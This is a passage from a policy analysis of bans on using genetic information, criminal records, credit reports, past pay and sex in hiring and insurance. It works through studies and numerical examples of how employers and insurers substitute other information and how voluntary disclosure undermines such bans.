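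Breaches involving family history, however, probably do go unseen. Illinois has had a genetic privacy law since 1998 that also forbids employers to ask about relatives' illnesses. Lawyers filed two class actions under it in 2021, none in 2022, and at least 20 in eight months of 2023, according to Faegre Drinker's *Employers Beware Sudden Spike in Class Actions* (2023). Lawyers probably noticed that the law provides damages of $2,500 to $15,000, since employers surely did not all start asking the question at once. Bloomberg Tax's *Avoid Illinois Genetic Privacy Lawsuits With Training, Consent* (2026) reports that lawyers had filed dozens of cases by early 2026. These are allegations, and many employers dispute that their questions count as requests for genetic information. But judges refused to dismiss early suits against United Airlines and Union Pacific, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetic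 Privacy Suits Rise as Employers Probe Medical Histories*.

Areheart and Roberts found that in federal cases, too, claims about requests for family history had generally been the most successful. The EEOC sued Dollar General on behalf of 498 applicants for warehouse jobs who had answered questions about their relatives, more people than filed GINA charges nationwide in any year in the table. The company paid $1 million to settle these claims and the disability claims, and it dropped the exams for those jobs once the suit began.

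Breaches of the rule against *using* genetic information are even harder to detect. Applicants know when they have been asked about a mother's cancer, even if they don't know the question is illegal, but those turned down because of the answer get the same rejection letter as everyone else. Only a few of the 48 cases came from people who were refused a job, while 26 came from people who were fired. Many plaintiffs lost because they could not show that the employer even had the information. The Act's ban on asking for genetic information is therefore more useful than its ban on using it, and would do more if applicants knew about it.

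### Whether people still fear the test

Congress also wanted Americans to take genetic tests and join research, so it passed the Act partly to "allay their concerns about the potential for discrimination", a phrase from the Act quoted in *The law of genetic privacy*. Before the Act, 31% of Americans said worry about who would see their genetic information would stop them from taking a test.

The law may not have changed much for the general public, because fewer than 20% of people had heard of it in one survey cited by Tiller, McInerney-Leo and colleagues (2021) in *Study protocol*. People who knew the law did worry less. In 2000 and again in 2014, researchers asked American genetic counsellors what they would do if they were at risk of an inherited cancer, and the later group was more comfortable giving personal details when taking a test. Clinicians outside genetics were less reassured,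 and 75% of more than 1,000 physicians and nurse practitioners believed that fear of discrimination would keep patients from testing.

Much of the remaining fear concerns life insurance. In Cherny and colleagues' survey, 77% of counsellors had seen a patient decline a genetic test because of worries about life cover (83% in the United States and 63% elsewhere). These figures count counsellors who had *ever* had such a patient, so they show that the fear is widespread among clinics but give little indication of how many patients forgo a test. In Denmark, where insurers may not ask about genetic risk, health professionals reported that such worries stopped testing in 1 case in 200. At that rate, a counsellor who had seen 300 patients would have a 78% chance of having met at least one who declined for this reason.

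### Three countries' rules for life insurers

Britain's rule is a 2001 agreement between the government and the insurance industry, now set out in a code. Insurers may not use predictive genetic tests, meaning tests of people without symptoms, except that applicants for more than £500,000 of life cover must disclose a predictive test for Huntington's disease. A positive result means the disease is close to certain, so it is more useful to an insurer than almost any other result. Some people in Britain still reported difficulty getting cover after the agreement began.

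Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 is much broader. It applies to anyone who offers goods or services, sets no financial limit, and lets an insurer use a test result only with the person's express consent. But it restricts test results, not family history. According to a Canadian study cited by Cherny and colleagues, insurers have rewritten their definitions and consent forms but may still get round the law by asking about relatives and using broad wording that confuses applicants. GINA's definition is meant to prevent this kind of substitution. Insurers can use many other proxies in pricing, as the EU's ban on pricing by sex shows.

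Australia first relied on insurers to regulate themselves. In 2018 a parliamentary committee recommended a ban on the use of genetic results, similar to the British one. In July 2019 the Financial Services Council, the insurers' trade body, introduced a moratorium that applied only to cover of up to A$500,000 for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness, and A$4,000 a month for income protection. Above those sums insurers could ask for any genetic result. The moratorium was not legally enforceable, and no government body oversaw it.

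| Rule | Legal force | Test results a life insurer may use |
|---|---|---|
| UK code, from 2001 | Agreement with government | Huntington's, for cover above £500,000 |
| Canada's Act, 2017 | Statute | Those the applicant expressly agrees to share |
| Australian moratorium, 2019 | Industry promise | Any result, above the set sums |
| Australian Act, 2026 | Statute with penalties | Volunteered results that do the applicant no harm |

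### What the Australian evaluation found

The Australian government paid a team led from Monash University to evaluate the moratorium between 2020 and 2023. In the project, called A-GLIMMER, the team planned to gather evidence from consumers, health professionals, genetic researchers and the financial industry. They also planned to judge the moratorium against the parliamentary committee's aims, which included reducing fear of testing and ending genetic discrimination by life insurers.

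Its consumer survey, reported by Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues (2023) in *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*, ran from October 2021 to February 2022. The 367 respondents had taken a genetic test for a disease that appears in adulthood, or were eligible for one. Only 16% had heard of the moratorium, and 42 of those 54 people said it made no difference to their decision about testing. Overall, 82% thought life insurers should not be allowed to use genetic results, and 88% wanted legislation.

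The moratorium's financial limits were also unpopular. Only 16% of respondents thought a limit of A$500,000 or less was right, and one called the moratorium "tokenistic" because most people's mortgages exceed the limit. This complaint is only partly fair, because half of working Australians with life cover held A$143,000 or less in 2017, so the moratorium would have protected most policies of the usual size. It did least for home buyers, who are among the most likely to apply for a new policy.

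For *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* (2024), Muller, Gallacher and colleagues then interviewed 27 people, nearly all from the survey. One woman said that her brother had avoided testing to protect his life insurance. A man with Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel cancer, pointed out that he could have kept his access to cover by not finding out he had it, but his risk of cancer would then have been greater. Others complained that insurers ignored the steps they had taken to lower their risk, such as regular screening. Australian law did not allow insurers to ignore these steps, because it required them to base decisions about cover on relevant evidence.

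There is strong evidence of what went wrong but only weak evidence of how often it happened. The team recruited through patient groups and gave priority in the interviews to people who had experienced discrimination. About 71% of those surveyed had taken their test before the moratorium existed. The survey also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the moratorium reduced fear. Five in six respondents had never heard of the moratorium, so it could hardly have reassured them. This finding is the most solid, since members of patient groups are probably better informed than most Australians.

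A statute does not solve that problem by itself, as the low awareness of GINA shows, but it gives doctors something simpler to tell patients. A counsellor explaining the moratorium had to cover several sums of money for different kinds of policy and warn that the industry could change its mind.

### The 2026 ban and volunteered results

Parliament passed a ban on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 8 October. An insurer may not consider "protected genetic information" when deciding whether to offer life cover or on what terms. It also may not ask for such information or recommend a test. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, notes that, according to the government's explanation of the law, the ban also covers requests for a person's full medical records, which may contain test results. Insurers face criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Clyde & Co's guide *The Prohibition on Adverse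 Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026) advises that they also have to remove genetic results from pricing models and automated tools, where old data may remain.

Australia's ban covers relatives' genetic tests but not their diagnosed diseases, so an insurer there can still charge an applicant more because their mother had breast cancer. An American employer, by contrast, may not ask about the mother's illness.

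Applicants may volunteer a test result if they do so knowingly, without prompting and with written consent, and the insurer may not use it to their disadvantage. The aim is clearly to help people with favorable results. Someone whose father had Huntington's disease but who tested negative can show the result and avoid a higher price.

People who don't disclose genetic test results may pay more for insurance, even if every insurer obeys the ban. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with a disease caused by a single gene, and 50 of them carry the gene. Insuring a carrier costs $3,000 a year, and insuring anyone else costs $1,000. An insurer that knows only the family history charges them all $2,000. If all 50 non-carriers get tested and volunteer their results, they pay $1,000, and the insurer is left with 50 carriers who each cost $3,000. When it reviews its claims, it will want to raise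 the price for people with the family history to $3,000, although it has never seen a result showing that someone carries the gene. If only 20 non-carriers volunteer their results, the remaining 80 applicants cost an average of $2,250, so the increase depends on how many non-carriers choose to get tested and share their results.

Banning volunteered results would prevent this, but people with favourable results would then keep paying higher premiums because of their relatives' illnesses. Lawmakers who stop employers from asking about past pay face a similar choice about whether job applicants may volunteer it. Australia's rule has been in force for two months, so nobody knows yet how many insurance applicants will use it. Parliament has required a review after five years.

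### Adverse selection

Insurers' strongest objection to all these bans is adverse selection, in which people who know they are a bad risk buy more cover than others and the insurer cannot tell who they are. The average claim rises, so the insurer raises its prices, which drives away some healthy customers and raises the average claim again. Employers do not face this problem, because people do not apply for more jobs after a bad test result.

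How much this costs depends on how many people know that they carry a risky gene, how much the gene raises their claims, and how much extra cover they buy. With *s* for the share of people who know, *r* for their claims per dollar of cover relative to everyone else's, and *w* for the cover they buy relative to everyone else, the average cost of a dollar of cover is

*(1 − s + s·w·r) / (1 − s + s·w)*

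where 1 is the cost for someone without the gene. Suppose 5 people in 1,000 carry a gene that triples their claims. If they buy as much cover as other people (*w* = 1), the average cost is 1.01. Insurers were already paying that extra 1% before anyone could test for the gene, because carriers have always been among their customers. If carriers learn their status and buy four times as much cover, the average cost rises to 1.039. Adverse selection has therefore added 2.9%.

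| People who know they carry the gene | Their claims per dollar of cover | Cover they buy | Cost added by adverse selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 3 times | 4 times | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 times | 4 times | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 times | 40 times | 7.4% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 3 times | 4 times | 23% |

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and they omit the healthy customers who would leave as prices rose. They do suggest why the British code makes an exception for Huntington's disease above £500,000. A rare but devastating gene costs insurers little unless its carriers buy very large policies, so the exception deals with the worst case and leaves nearly everyone else protected.

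The Australian parliamentary committee thought that insurers had overstated the problem and that protecting people from a duty to disclose was more important. The conduct of British insurers supports this view, since they have worked under their agreement for 25 years with a single exception. Australia's moratorium is weaker evidence, because most people surveyed did not know about it and so could not exploit it. The ignorance that kept patients afraid probably also protected insurers.

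Bans may also save insurers some money. A person who takes a test and then has regular screening may live longer, and so pay premiums for longer, than one who avoids the test out of fear. Insurers can still use other information, including existing illness and, in Australia, relatives' diagnoses.

The objection will probably get stronger. Park and colleagues expect polygenic scores for common conditions such as heart disease and cancer to become a routine part of medical care. If so, the share of customers who know they are at high risk could grow from a few in 1,000 to several in 100, the case shown in the last row of the table. A total ban that costs little today could then become expensive, and a government might have to choose between a British-style exception for large policies and higher prices for everyone.

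### Whether it helps to ban early

The American experience offers some evidence that a practice is easier to ban before it spreads. Private industry opposed the polygraph ban, and several trades won exemptions from it. GINA passed almost unanimously, and no trade got a general right to screen its applicants' genes. There was no established genetic-testing business for employers to defend, nor a tested replacement like the written honesty exam. Congress still argued over the bill for 13 years.

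Life insurers, by contrast, had a use for genetic results, and Congress exempted them. The exemption has lasted, although some states have acted on their own. Florida, for example, has banned life insurers from using genetic results. Australia's Law Reform Commission recommended safeguards in 2003, but a statutory ban took another 23 years. Britain acted in 2001, when few people had taken a predictive test, and its agreement has needed little change. But Canada did not introduce its outright ban until 2017, so acting early is not essential.

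Passing a ban early does not end practices that are already routine. The clearest breaches of GINA involve medical exams that include questions about relatives, which were common long before genome sequencing. Employers were probably using an old form more than trying to screen out bad genes. As the Illinois lawsuits show, ending such a habit depends more on enforcement than on how early the law was passed.

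Lawmakers who act early must also define a technology they have not yet seen. Congress wrote GINA with tests for single genes in mind. A modern risk score may combine thousands of genetic variants with age, cholesterol and other measurements that the Act does not count as genetic. Park and colleagues argue that GINA should still cover such a score because its text and purpose support this, though the statute does not address the question explicitly. Employers have had little reason to test the point in court, because no score predicted illness well enough to affect a hiring decision when Congress banned its use.

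## Bans on asking job applicants about criminal records, credit and past pay

Most American employers want to know whether an applicant has a criminal record, whereas hardly any were testing workers' genes when Congress banned the practice. "Ban the box" laws, named after the yes/no tick boxes on application forms, stop employers from asking about criminal records at the start of hiring. Unlike the bans on polygraphs and genetic questions, these laws mostly delay the question, and the employer may still run a check later. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) counts 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version, although only 15 of the states extend it to private firms. Fewer states restrict the use of credit reports in hiring, and some bar questions about past pay.

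Economists have run experiments on employers and studied job adverts and employment surveys to see what employers did instead under these newer bans. This evidence is much better than the evidence on the polygraph ban, since nobody measured how many written honesty tests that ban caused.

### How removing a question can hurt people with nothing to hide

Suppose an employer never knowingly hires anyone with a criminal record and receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 25 people have a record, and in group B, 6 do. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) quotes an estimate that about 25% of Black Americans and about 6% of all other Americans have a felony (serious crime) conviction.

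The employer scores every CV from 0 to 100. Scores are spread evenly, and people with records score as well as anyone else. An interview takes time, so the employer calls an applicant back only if the score multiplied by the chance that the person has no record is at least 50.

While the form asks about records, the employer knows who has one and calls back every applicant without a record who scores 50 or more, whichever group they belong to. Once the question is removed, the employer can only estimate the chance of a clean record from the applicant's group. Applicants from group A have a 75% chance of a clean record and now need a score of 67 for a callback, while those from group B have a 94% chance and need 53.

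| Applicants | Callback rate with the question | Callback rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, no record (75 people) | 50% | 33% |
| Group A, record (25 people) | 0% | 33% |
| Group B, no record (94 people) | 50% | 47% |
| Group B, record (6 people) | 0% | 47% |

This is statistical discrimination. People without a record lose a third of their callbacks in group A but only about 6% in group B. People with records get interviews for the first time, but these don't lead to jobs if the employer still rejects the applicants after a background check. In that case, callbacks that could end in a job fall from 37.5 to 25 in group A and from 47 to 44 in group B.

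The result depends heavily on the employer's beliefs and on how selective it can be. If it wrongly thinks that 40% of group A have records, the group's callback rate drops to 17%. If it is short of applicants and lowers the bar from 50 to 20, the callback rate for members of group A without a record falls much less, from 80% to 73%, and the group's total callbacks rise from 60 to 73. *Ban The Box?* (Patty and Penn, 2022) shows that, depending on the labour market, hiding the record can help both employer and applicant, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense, so theory cannot settle whether such a ban is a good idea.

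### Fifteen thousand fictitious applications

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2017), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place banned questions about criminal records on application forms in 2015. Each applicant had a distinctively Black or white name, and some had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about records, so their forms did not change, and they served as a comparison group for those that had to remove the question.

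Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record than applicants with one. White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After these employers removed the question, white applicants received 43% more.

The 40% gap in the worked case is a coincidence that depends on setting the bar at 50. A bar of 40 would give 23%, and a bar of 60 would give 81%. Agan and Starr's own explanation is that employers overestimate how much conviction rates differ by race, as in the case where the employer believes the figure is 40%.

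The pattern of gains and losses also resembles the table. After the ban, employers called back Black applicants at a rate between the old rates for Black men with and without records. White men with records gained the most, apparently because employers assumed that a white applicant had no record. According to EconoFact's *The Effects of 'Ban the Box' on the Employment of Black Men*, Black men with records gained a little, and those without records lost more than that.

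The experiment also tested two other possible signs of time in prison, a one-year gap in work history and an equivalency certificate instead of a high school diploma. Neither made a significant difference to callbacks. Employers seem to have used race as a proxy for a criminal record instead, although US law forbids this even when the generalisation behind it is accurate.

However, the experiment measured only callbacks, because the invented men could not attend interviews. Advocates of these laws have always expected the interview to help applicants with records. One said that "Rejection is harder once a personal relationship has been formed". If that is right, some men with records would have gone on to get jobs, which callback counts can't show. The experiment also covers only entry-level jobs in two places shortly after the law changed.

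### Did Black men lose jobs as well as callbacks?

Doleac and Hansen (2018) looked at actual employment in *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, published in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2020. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare places that had adopted a ban with places that had not yet done so, from 2004 to 2014. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree because this group includes many of the people the laws aim to help and many who could suffer from statistical discrimination. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men in this group and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men is less certain.

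Some of the details fit statistical discrimination well. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have recently left prison, were more likely to have a job after a ban. White men gained where the law covered private firms. The losses were larger when national unemployment was high, as the worked case predicts for an employer with many applicants. They were smaller where Black residents made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there cannot fill their vacancies while avoiding Black applicants.

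The size of the effect is harder to believe, because before 2014 most of these laws bound only public employers. About 5% of these young men worked for state or local government. If the laws had affected only those jobs, a fall of 3.4 points would mean that about two-thirds of the jobs had disappeared. Private firms may have copied the public sector, and more than 100 large companies signed a federal pledge to give people with records a fair chance. But a chain that changed its forms everywhere would also have affected places without a ban, so it would not have created a difference between places with and without one.

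Kaestner and Wang reproduced the early result, a fall of three to four points between 2004 and 2014, and traced it to bans that covered only state employees. Those bans appeared to cut young Black men's employment by about 10 points, even though only 2% of the sample held state jobs. The apparent effect was close to zero in places with many state workers and large in places with few, the opposite of what a real effect should produce. For 2014 to 2019, when many more laws covered private firms, they found a small rise that could easily be chance, and over the whole period they found no significant effect. They suspect that the early result is spurious, though they accept that a tighter labour market after 2014 could also explain the change.

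One calculation is less useful. It converts the 3.4-point loss into a 5.7-point loss among men with criminal histories, based on the assumption that the laws affect only them. But under statistical discrimination, the loss falls on men without records.

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a Census Bureau working paper later published in a journal, found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. They corrected the errors and reran the analysis on two surveys. In the Current Population Survey, the estimates stayed about the same size. In the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey, they detected no effect on employment, and the difference between the two surveys' results was statistically significant. They found no evidence that the makeup of the samples or the respondents' weights explained the difference, and only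 limited evidence that it arose because one survey is monthly and the other annual.

Doleac and Hansen had already given a reason to prefer the smaller survey. The larger one, the American Community Survey, changed its employment questions in 2008, and according to its documentation, the years before and after should not be compared. When they used only the later years, they found a significant loss for young Black men there as well. Burton and Wasser's correction weakens this argument, because the larger survey had enough respondents to detect an effect about the size of the one in the smaller survey.

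The evidence that these laws reduced callbacks for young Black men is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduced their employment. Both findings can be true, because the experiment dealt with private employers that removed the question from their forms, while the surveys mostly cover laws that applied to a small part of the job market. Enforcement was also weak. In the Minneapolis area in 2016, 21% of businesses still had the question on their applications, and another 23% had replaced it with a notice about background checks.

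The newest evidence, from *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (Karim 2026), concerns bans on private employers. Using data from 2010 to 2023, Karim found that after a ban, people with private-sector jobs had higher wages and showed some sign of working in more skilled occupations, while private-sector employment fell slightly. He found little evidence that these effects were concentrated in any racial group. Part of the wage gain may come from firms hiring fewer low-paid people, which raises the average wage without anyone getting a raise. That would fit Karim's finding that a ban no longer had a significant effect on the chance of holding a highly skilled job once he included people without jobs.

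### Whether people with records gained

The laws were meant to help people with criminal records, so a ban that did so might be justified even if it did some harm to others. Kaestner and Wang review three studies that followed people with records. One found that Massachusetts's ban reduced their employment by two to three percentage points, though Kaestner and Wang doubt its method. Another found no effect in Seattle. The third found that bans made young adults with convictions four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job, a large increase on a low base, but did not change their other employment.

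In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) used the files of one employer, the University of Texas Medical Branch. In September 2014 it removed the question about criminal records from its application form and forbade interviewers to ask about them. It also stopped withdrawing offers over an offence unless the offence was relevant to the job. They examined about 23,000 applications that had reached the background check, which came after a conditional offer. If the policy had worked, a larger share of these applicants should have had records. Both that share and the chance that applicants with records passed the check barely changed.

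Offers to people convicted of drunk driving fell slightly once managers could no longer see applicants' records. Drunk driving was not the offence managers had disliked most when they could see records, so they were probably not asking about them in secret. More likely, they gave more weight to impressions of personality that happen to go with certain offences. The study covers one employer, a hospital system with a fairly educated workforce, and has no comparison group, so it shows how a ban can fail inside a well-run organisation but not how often that happens. *Beyond the record*, a British article, makes the related point that later disclosure may only postpone rejection for people with the most stigmatised convictions.

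### The case for keeping the ban

The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group that supports these laws, responded to the first studies in *Racial Profiling in Hiring* (Emsellem and Avery, 2016). Emsellem and Avery blame the harm those studies found on employers who treat Black applicants as probable criminals. That is already illegal, so they want the government to enforce the law and keep the ban. They also point out that the groups that gained in Doleac and Hansen's results, older Black men without degrees and young Black women with degrees, are together larger than the group that lost. Public hiring of people with records had also risen, by 33% in Washington, D.C., after its 2014 law and sevenfold over four years in Durham, North Carolina.

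They are surely right about where the moral blame lies, but a rejected applicant gets no explanation, and nobody can sue over a missing callback without comparing many applications, as Agan and Starr did. The hiring figures show that public employers can hire more people with records when they want to, but a rise in one city, without a comparison, may have other causes, such as a growing payroll. Doleac and Hansen also doubt that employers caused the gain among educated Black women, some of whom may have started working because their partners could not find jobs.

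The other studies also disagree on the remedy. Doleac hopes governments will repeal the laws. Agan and Starr conclude more cautiously that a ban alone is counterproductive for reducing racial disparity. They suggest combining it with larger tax credits for hiring people with records, or with stronger enforcement against discrimination, which they admit has historically been difficult. By contrast, Shoag and Veuger (2016), in *Banning the Box*, found that employment in high-crime neighbourhoods rose by up to 4% and that Black men gained on balance. Employers also raised their experience requirements. Critics doubt a gain of that size because few residents of a high-crime neighbourhood have a record.

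### Credit checks and the demand for degrees

In a 2012 industry survey, 47% of American employers said they used credit information to screen applicants. A credit report shows a person's debts and missed payments, and the companies that sell these reports present them as evidence of character or fraud risk. Washington State restricted their use in hiring in 2007, and ten other states had followed by the time of the main studies. Nearly all of these laws exempt some jobs, typically in finance, management and security. These exemptions help researchers, because the effects of a ban should not appear in the exempt jobs.

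Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, matched credit files to employment figures for small neighbourhoods. After a ban on employer credit checks, employment rose by 1.9% to 3.3% in neighbourhoods where the average credit score was below about 620, a level that lenders consider poor. The gains were largest in relatively well-paid jobs and in the public sector. Employment in finance, which the laws usually exempt, did not change, so the bans probably caused the gains elsewhere.

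Employment fell, in relative terms, in the next band up, where average scores ran from 630 to 650. Clifford and Shoag found a likely reason in 74 million online job adverts. After a ban, more employers in low-credit areas asked for a college degree and previous experience. These requirements would have hurt people without a degree whose mediocre credit scores had been good enough to pass a check. This is some of the clearest evidence from any of these bans that employers replace a banned check with other requirements, because the adverts state them. The bans also hurt workers under 22, who have had less time to get a degree or experience.

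Black workers also did relatively badly, with the likelihood that a Black adult of prime working age was unemployed rising by one percentage point compared with the change for white adults. Cortés, Glover and Tasci found that employers posted fewer vacancies in industries the bans covered than in exempt ones, according to Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* If employers find it harder to pick good candidates, they get less out of each vacancy and may advertise fewer, which would hurt even applicants with perfect credit.

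### Why the losers can be the people with the worse scores

Bartik and Nelson (2025) found in *Deleting a Signal* that bans on credit checks reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary job losses among newly hired Black workers by 4 points. Critics of the checks had assumed that bans would help Black applicants, who have lower credit scores on average.

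In Bartik and Nelson's model, removing a signal typically harms the people for whom it was precise compared with the signals that remain. A group's average score matters less than how much an employer learns about an individual from a credit report beyond what it could learn in other ways. They estimate that the random error in what employers learn from other screening tools, such as interviews, has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. Employers therefore have more need of a credit report to correct a mistaken impression of a Black applicant.

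The logic is easier to follow with numbers. Clifford and Shoag describe the employer's estimate of an applicant as a weighted average of the group's average quality and the individual's signal:

*estimate = (1 − w) × group average + w × signal, where w = σ² / (σ² + γ²)*

σ is how much true quality varies between applicants, and γ is the size of the error in the signal. As the signal gets noisier, *w* falls from close to 1, where the employer judges the person, to close to 0, where the employer falls back on the group average. Combining two signals gives a more accurate one, whose precision (1/γ²) is the sum of their precisions.

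Suppose Black and white applicants have the same average quality and the same spread, with a standard deviation of 1. A credit report has an error of 1 for both groups. An interview has an error of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants. The employer hires anyone whose estimated quality is at least one standard deviation above average.

| Applicants | *w* with credit report and interview | Hired | *w* with interview only | Hired |
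|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.67 | 11.0% | 0.50 | 7.9% |
| Black | 0.58 | 9.5% | 0.28 | 3.0% |

Removing the credit report makes it harder for every excellent candidate to stand out. The hiring rate falls by less than a third for white applicants and by more than two-thirds for Black applicants, even though the report was equally accurate for both groups and the groups are equally good. These numbers are illustrative. A real employer with a fixed number of jobs would lower its hiring standard, so white applicants might gain overall and Black applicants would lose less than in the table.

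The model also makes sense of the job losses after hiring, because employers with less reliable information make more hiring mistakes and discover some of them only once the person is at work. It also fits earlier research on employers who added a source of information about applicants. Doleac and Hansen cite a study which found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers began to require drug tests, because applicants who did not use drugs could prove it. In another study, a national firm introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tended to score lower, and the racial makeup of its staff did not change.

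But a credit report can make hiring more precise and help Black job-seekers as a group while still unfairly keeping out a person whose debts came from a hospital bill. The model also assumes that employers will keep interviewing Black candidates less accurately than white ones. If employers learned to interview Black candidates as accurately as white ones, the same ban would hurt both groups equally in the example.

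### Who counts as the protected group

Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison reached a much more favourable conclusion. They studied unemployed people who said they had recently been unable to pay all their essential expenses, such as rent or utility bills, and who were therefore far more likely to have poor credit. After a ban, their job-finding rate rose by about 28%, which for someone with an average spell of unemployment means finding work seven weeks sooner and earning another $3,700. The gain appeared only among people looking for jobs that the laws covered. Those who found jobs also kept them longer than similar people in states without a ban, so there was no sign of worse matches in this group.

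| Study | People or jobs compared | What changed after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford and Shoag | Neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores | Employment up 1.9–3.3% |
| Clifford and Shoag | Neighbourhoods with slightly higher scores | Employment down, in relative terms |
| Friedberg and colleagues | Unemployed people in financial distress | Job-finding rate up about 28% |
| Bartik and Nelson | Black job-seekers | Job-finding rate down 3 percentage points |
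| Cortés, Glover and Tasci | Industries covered by a ban and exempt industries | Fewer vacancies in covered industries |

These results are compatible because they are about different people. People with bad credit reports gain when employers stop looking at them. People whose reports would have helped them lose, and many of them may be Black applicants whom employers would otherwise have underestimated. Black applicants with bad credit are in both groups, and the headline figures don't show how they fared. Friedberg and colleagues could not check this because their survey included few Black job-seekers in states with bans. When they selected their sample the way Bartik and Nelson had, their estimate of the overall effect became more negative, closer to Bartik and Nelson's.

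People in distress may also have found jobs faster only because other job-seekers found them more slowly. The distressed group accounted for about 28% of the unemployment spells in the survey. If both groups started with the same job-finding rate, a fall of about 11% in that rate among everyone else would cancel the gain. Friedberg and colleagues found no significant fall among the others, but they could not rule out one that large, and they found no effect on employment overall.

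Whether these bans worked therefore depends on whom legislators meant to protect. The bans seem to have done some good by stopping debt from keeping people out of work, which keeps them in debt, but they probably widened the racial gap in employment. Legislators usually argued that the bans would both help people in debt and narrow that gap, assuming that helping one group would help the other. The debate about criminal records has the same ambiguity, because people with records and young Black men are overlapping but different groups. The harm from whatever employers use in place of the banned information falls partly on the group the ban was supposed to help, which reduces the ban's net benefit.

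### Past pay, and applicants who tell anyway

The case for banning questions about past pay is that they let unfair pay follow workers from one job to the next. Suppose a woman earned $54,000 in a job that paid a man $60,000. If a new employer offers each of them a 10% rise, she gets $59,400 and he gets $66,000, although it gave both the same percentage rise.

Banning questions about past pay can also backfire. An employer that cannot ask may assume that women earn less and make them all lower offers. A woman who had earned more than the employer assumed then loses the evidence that would have corrected the assumption. But pay differs from a criminal record, because an employer can base an offer on the job's budget and what its current staff earn, without guessing anything about the applicant.

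Early evidence from California, whose ban on asking about past pay took effect in 2018, is mildly encouraging. Benjamin Hansen and Drew McNichols found that women's earnings rose by about 1% relative to men's. That is a small part of the pay gap, but a large effect was unlikely so soon because only people who change jobs can benefit directly.

The easiest way round a ban on asking is for applicants to volunteer the answer. Suppose five applicants earned $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and an employer offers each of them whatever it believes they earned before. If nobody reveals their pay, it offers everyone the average, $60,000. The two best-paid applicants do better by revealing theirs. The average for the other three is $50,000, so the applicant who earned $60,000 reveals it too. The average for the remaining two is $45,000, so the applicant who earned $50,000 does the same.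 The employer can then work out what the last applicant earned, so it knows everyone's pay without asking. Economists call this unravelling, and the same process could raise premiums for Australians who don't disclose a genetic test.

Unravelling is rarely complete. Some people consider their pay private, some do not realise that silence counts against them, and some hope that the employer will guess too high. Unravelling also requires employers to think worse of people who say nothing, and it seems that they do. Amanda Agan, who ran the ban-the-box experiment with Starr, later ran an experiment with Bo Cowgill and Laura Gee in which recruiters judged job applications. Candidates who disclosed higher past pay received higher offers, and recruiters thought worse of those who stayed silent. They penalised silent women less than silent men, perhaps because they expected women to be less forthcoming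 about money.

Applicants can still volunteer the information, which limits what a ban on questions can achieve. Those with high past pay can mention it and keep their advantage, so the ban mostly protects people with low past pay, and only as long as enough better-paid applicants also keep quiet. Volunteering is a smaller problem for the other two bans, at least at the application stage. An applicant with several convictions can still write "no convictions" on a CV, whereas a drug test or an official record check is harder to fake. Someone with an excellent credit score could attach the report, but few people would think to do that when applying for a job in a shop.

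California's law lets an employer consider an applicant's past pay when setting a salary if the applicant disclosed it voluntarily and without prompting. A ban on using volunteered pay information would be fairer to applicants who stay silent, but very hard to enforce, because a recruiter who has heard a number cannot forget it, and the offer letter does not explain how the firm set the salary.

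## The EU ban on setting insurance prices by sex

The EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex shows more clearly than the hiring bans how permitted information takes the place of banned information. Insurers set prices by formula, so anyone with the figures can work out the substitution. Employers who can no longer use a piece of information rely partly on hunches, which leave no record.

### The Test-Achats ruling

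A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from varying premiums or benefits by sex in contracts made after 21 December 2007. But governments could grant an exemption where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and every member state did so for life insurance. *Injustice by Generalization*, a critique of the EU court's later ruling, describes how two Belgian men, van Vugt and Basselier, objected to paying more for life cover than women of the same age. They and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged Belgium's exemption, and the country's Constitutional Court put the question to the EU's top court.

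In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011), known as Test-Achats (case C-236/09), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an exemption with no time limit was incompatible with the directive's purpose and with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It struck the exemption down from 21 December 2012. Accurate statistics were no defence for the insurers, just as accuracy is no defence under the Massachusetts lie detector law.

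The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explained what insurers could still do. The ban covered only new contracts, so a policy that renewed automatically could keep its old price. Insurers could keep recording sex to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance and interpret medical facts, since a family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk more than a man's. They could also aim advertising at one sex. Age and disability remained lawful pricing factors.

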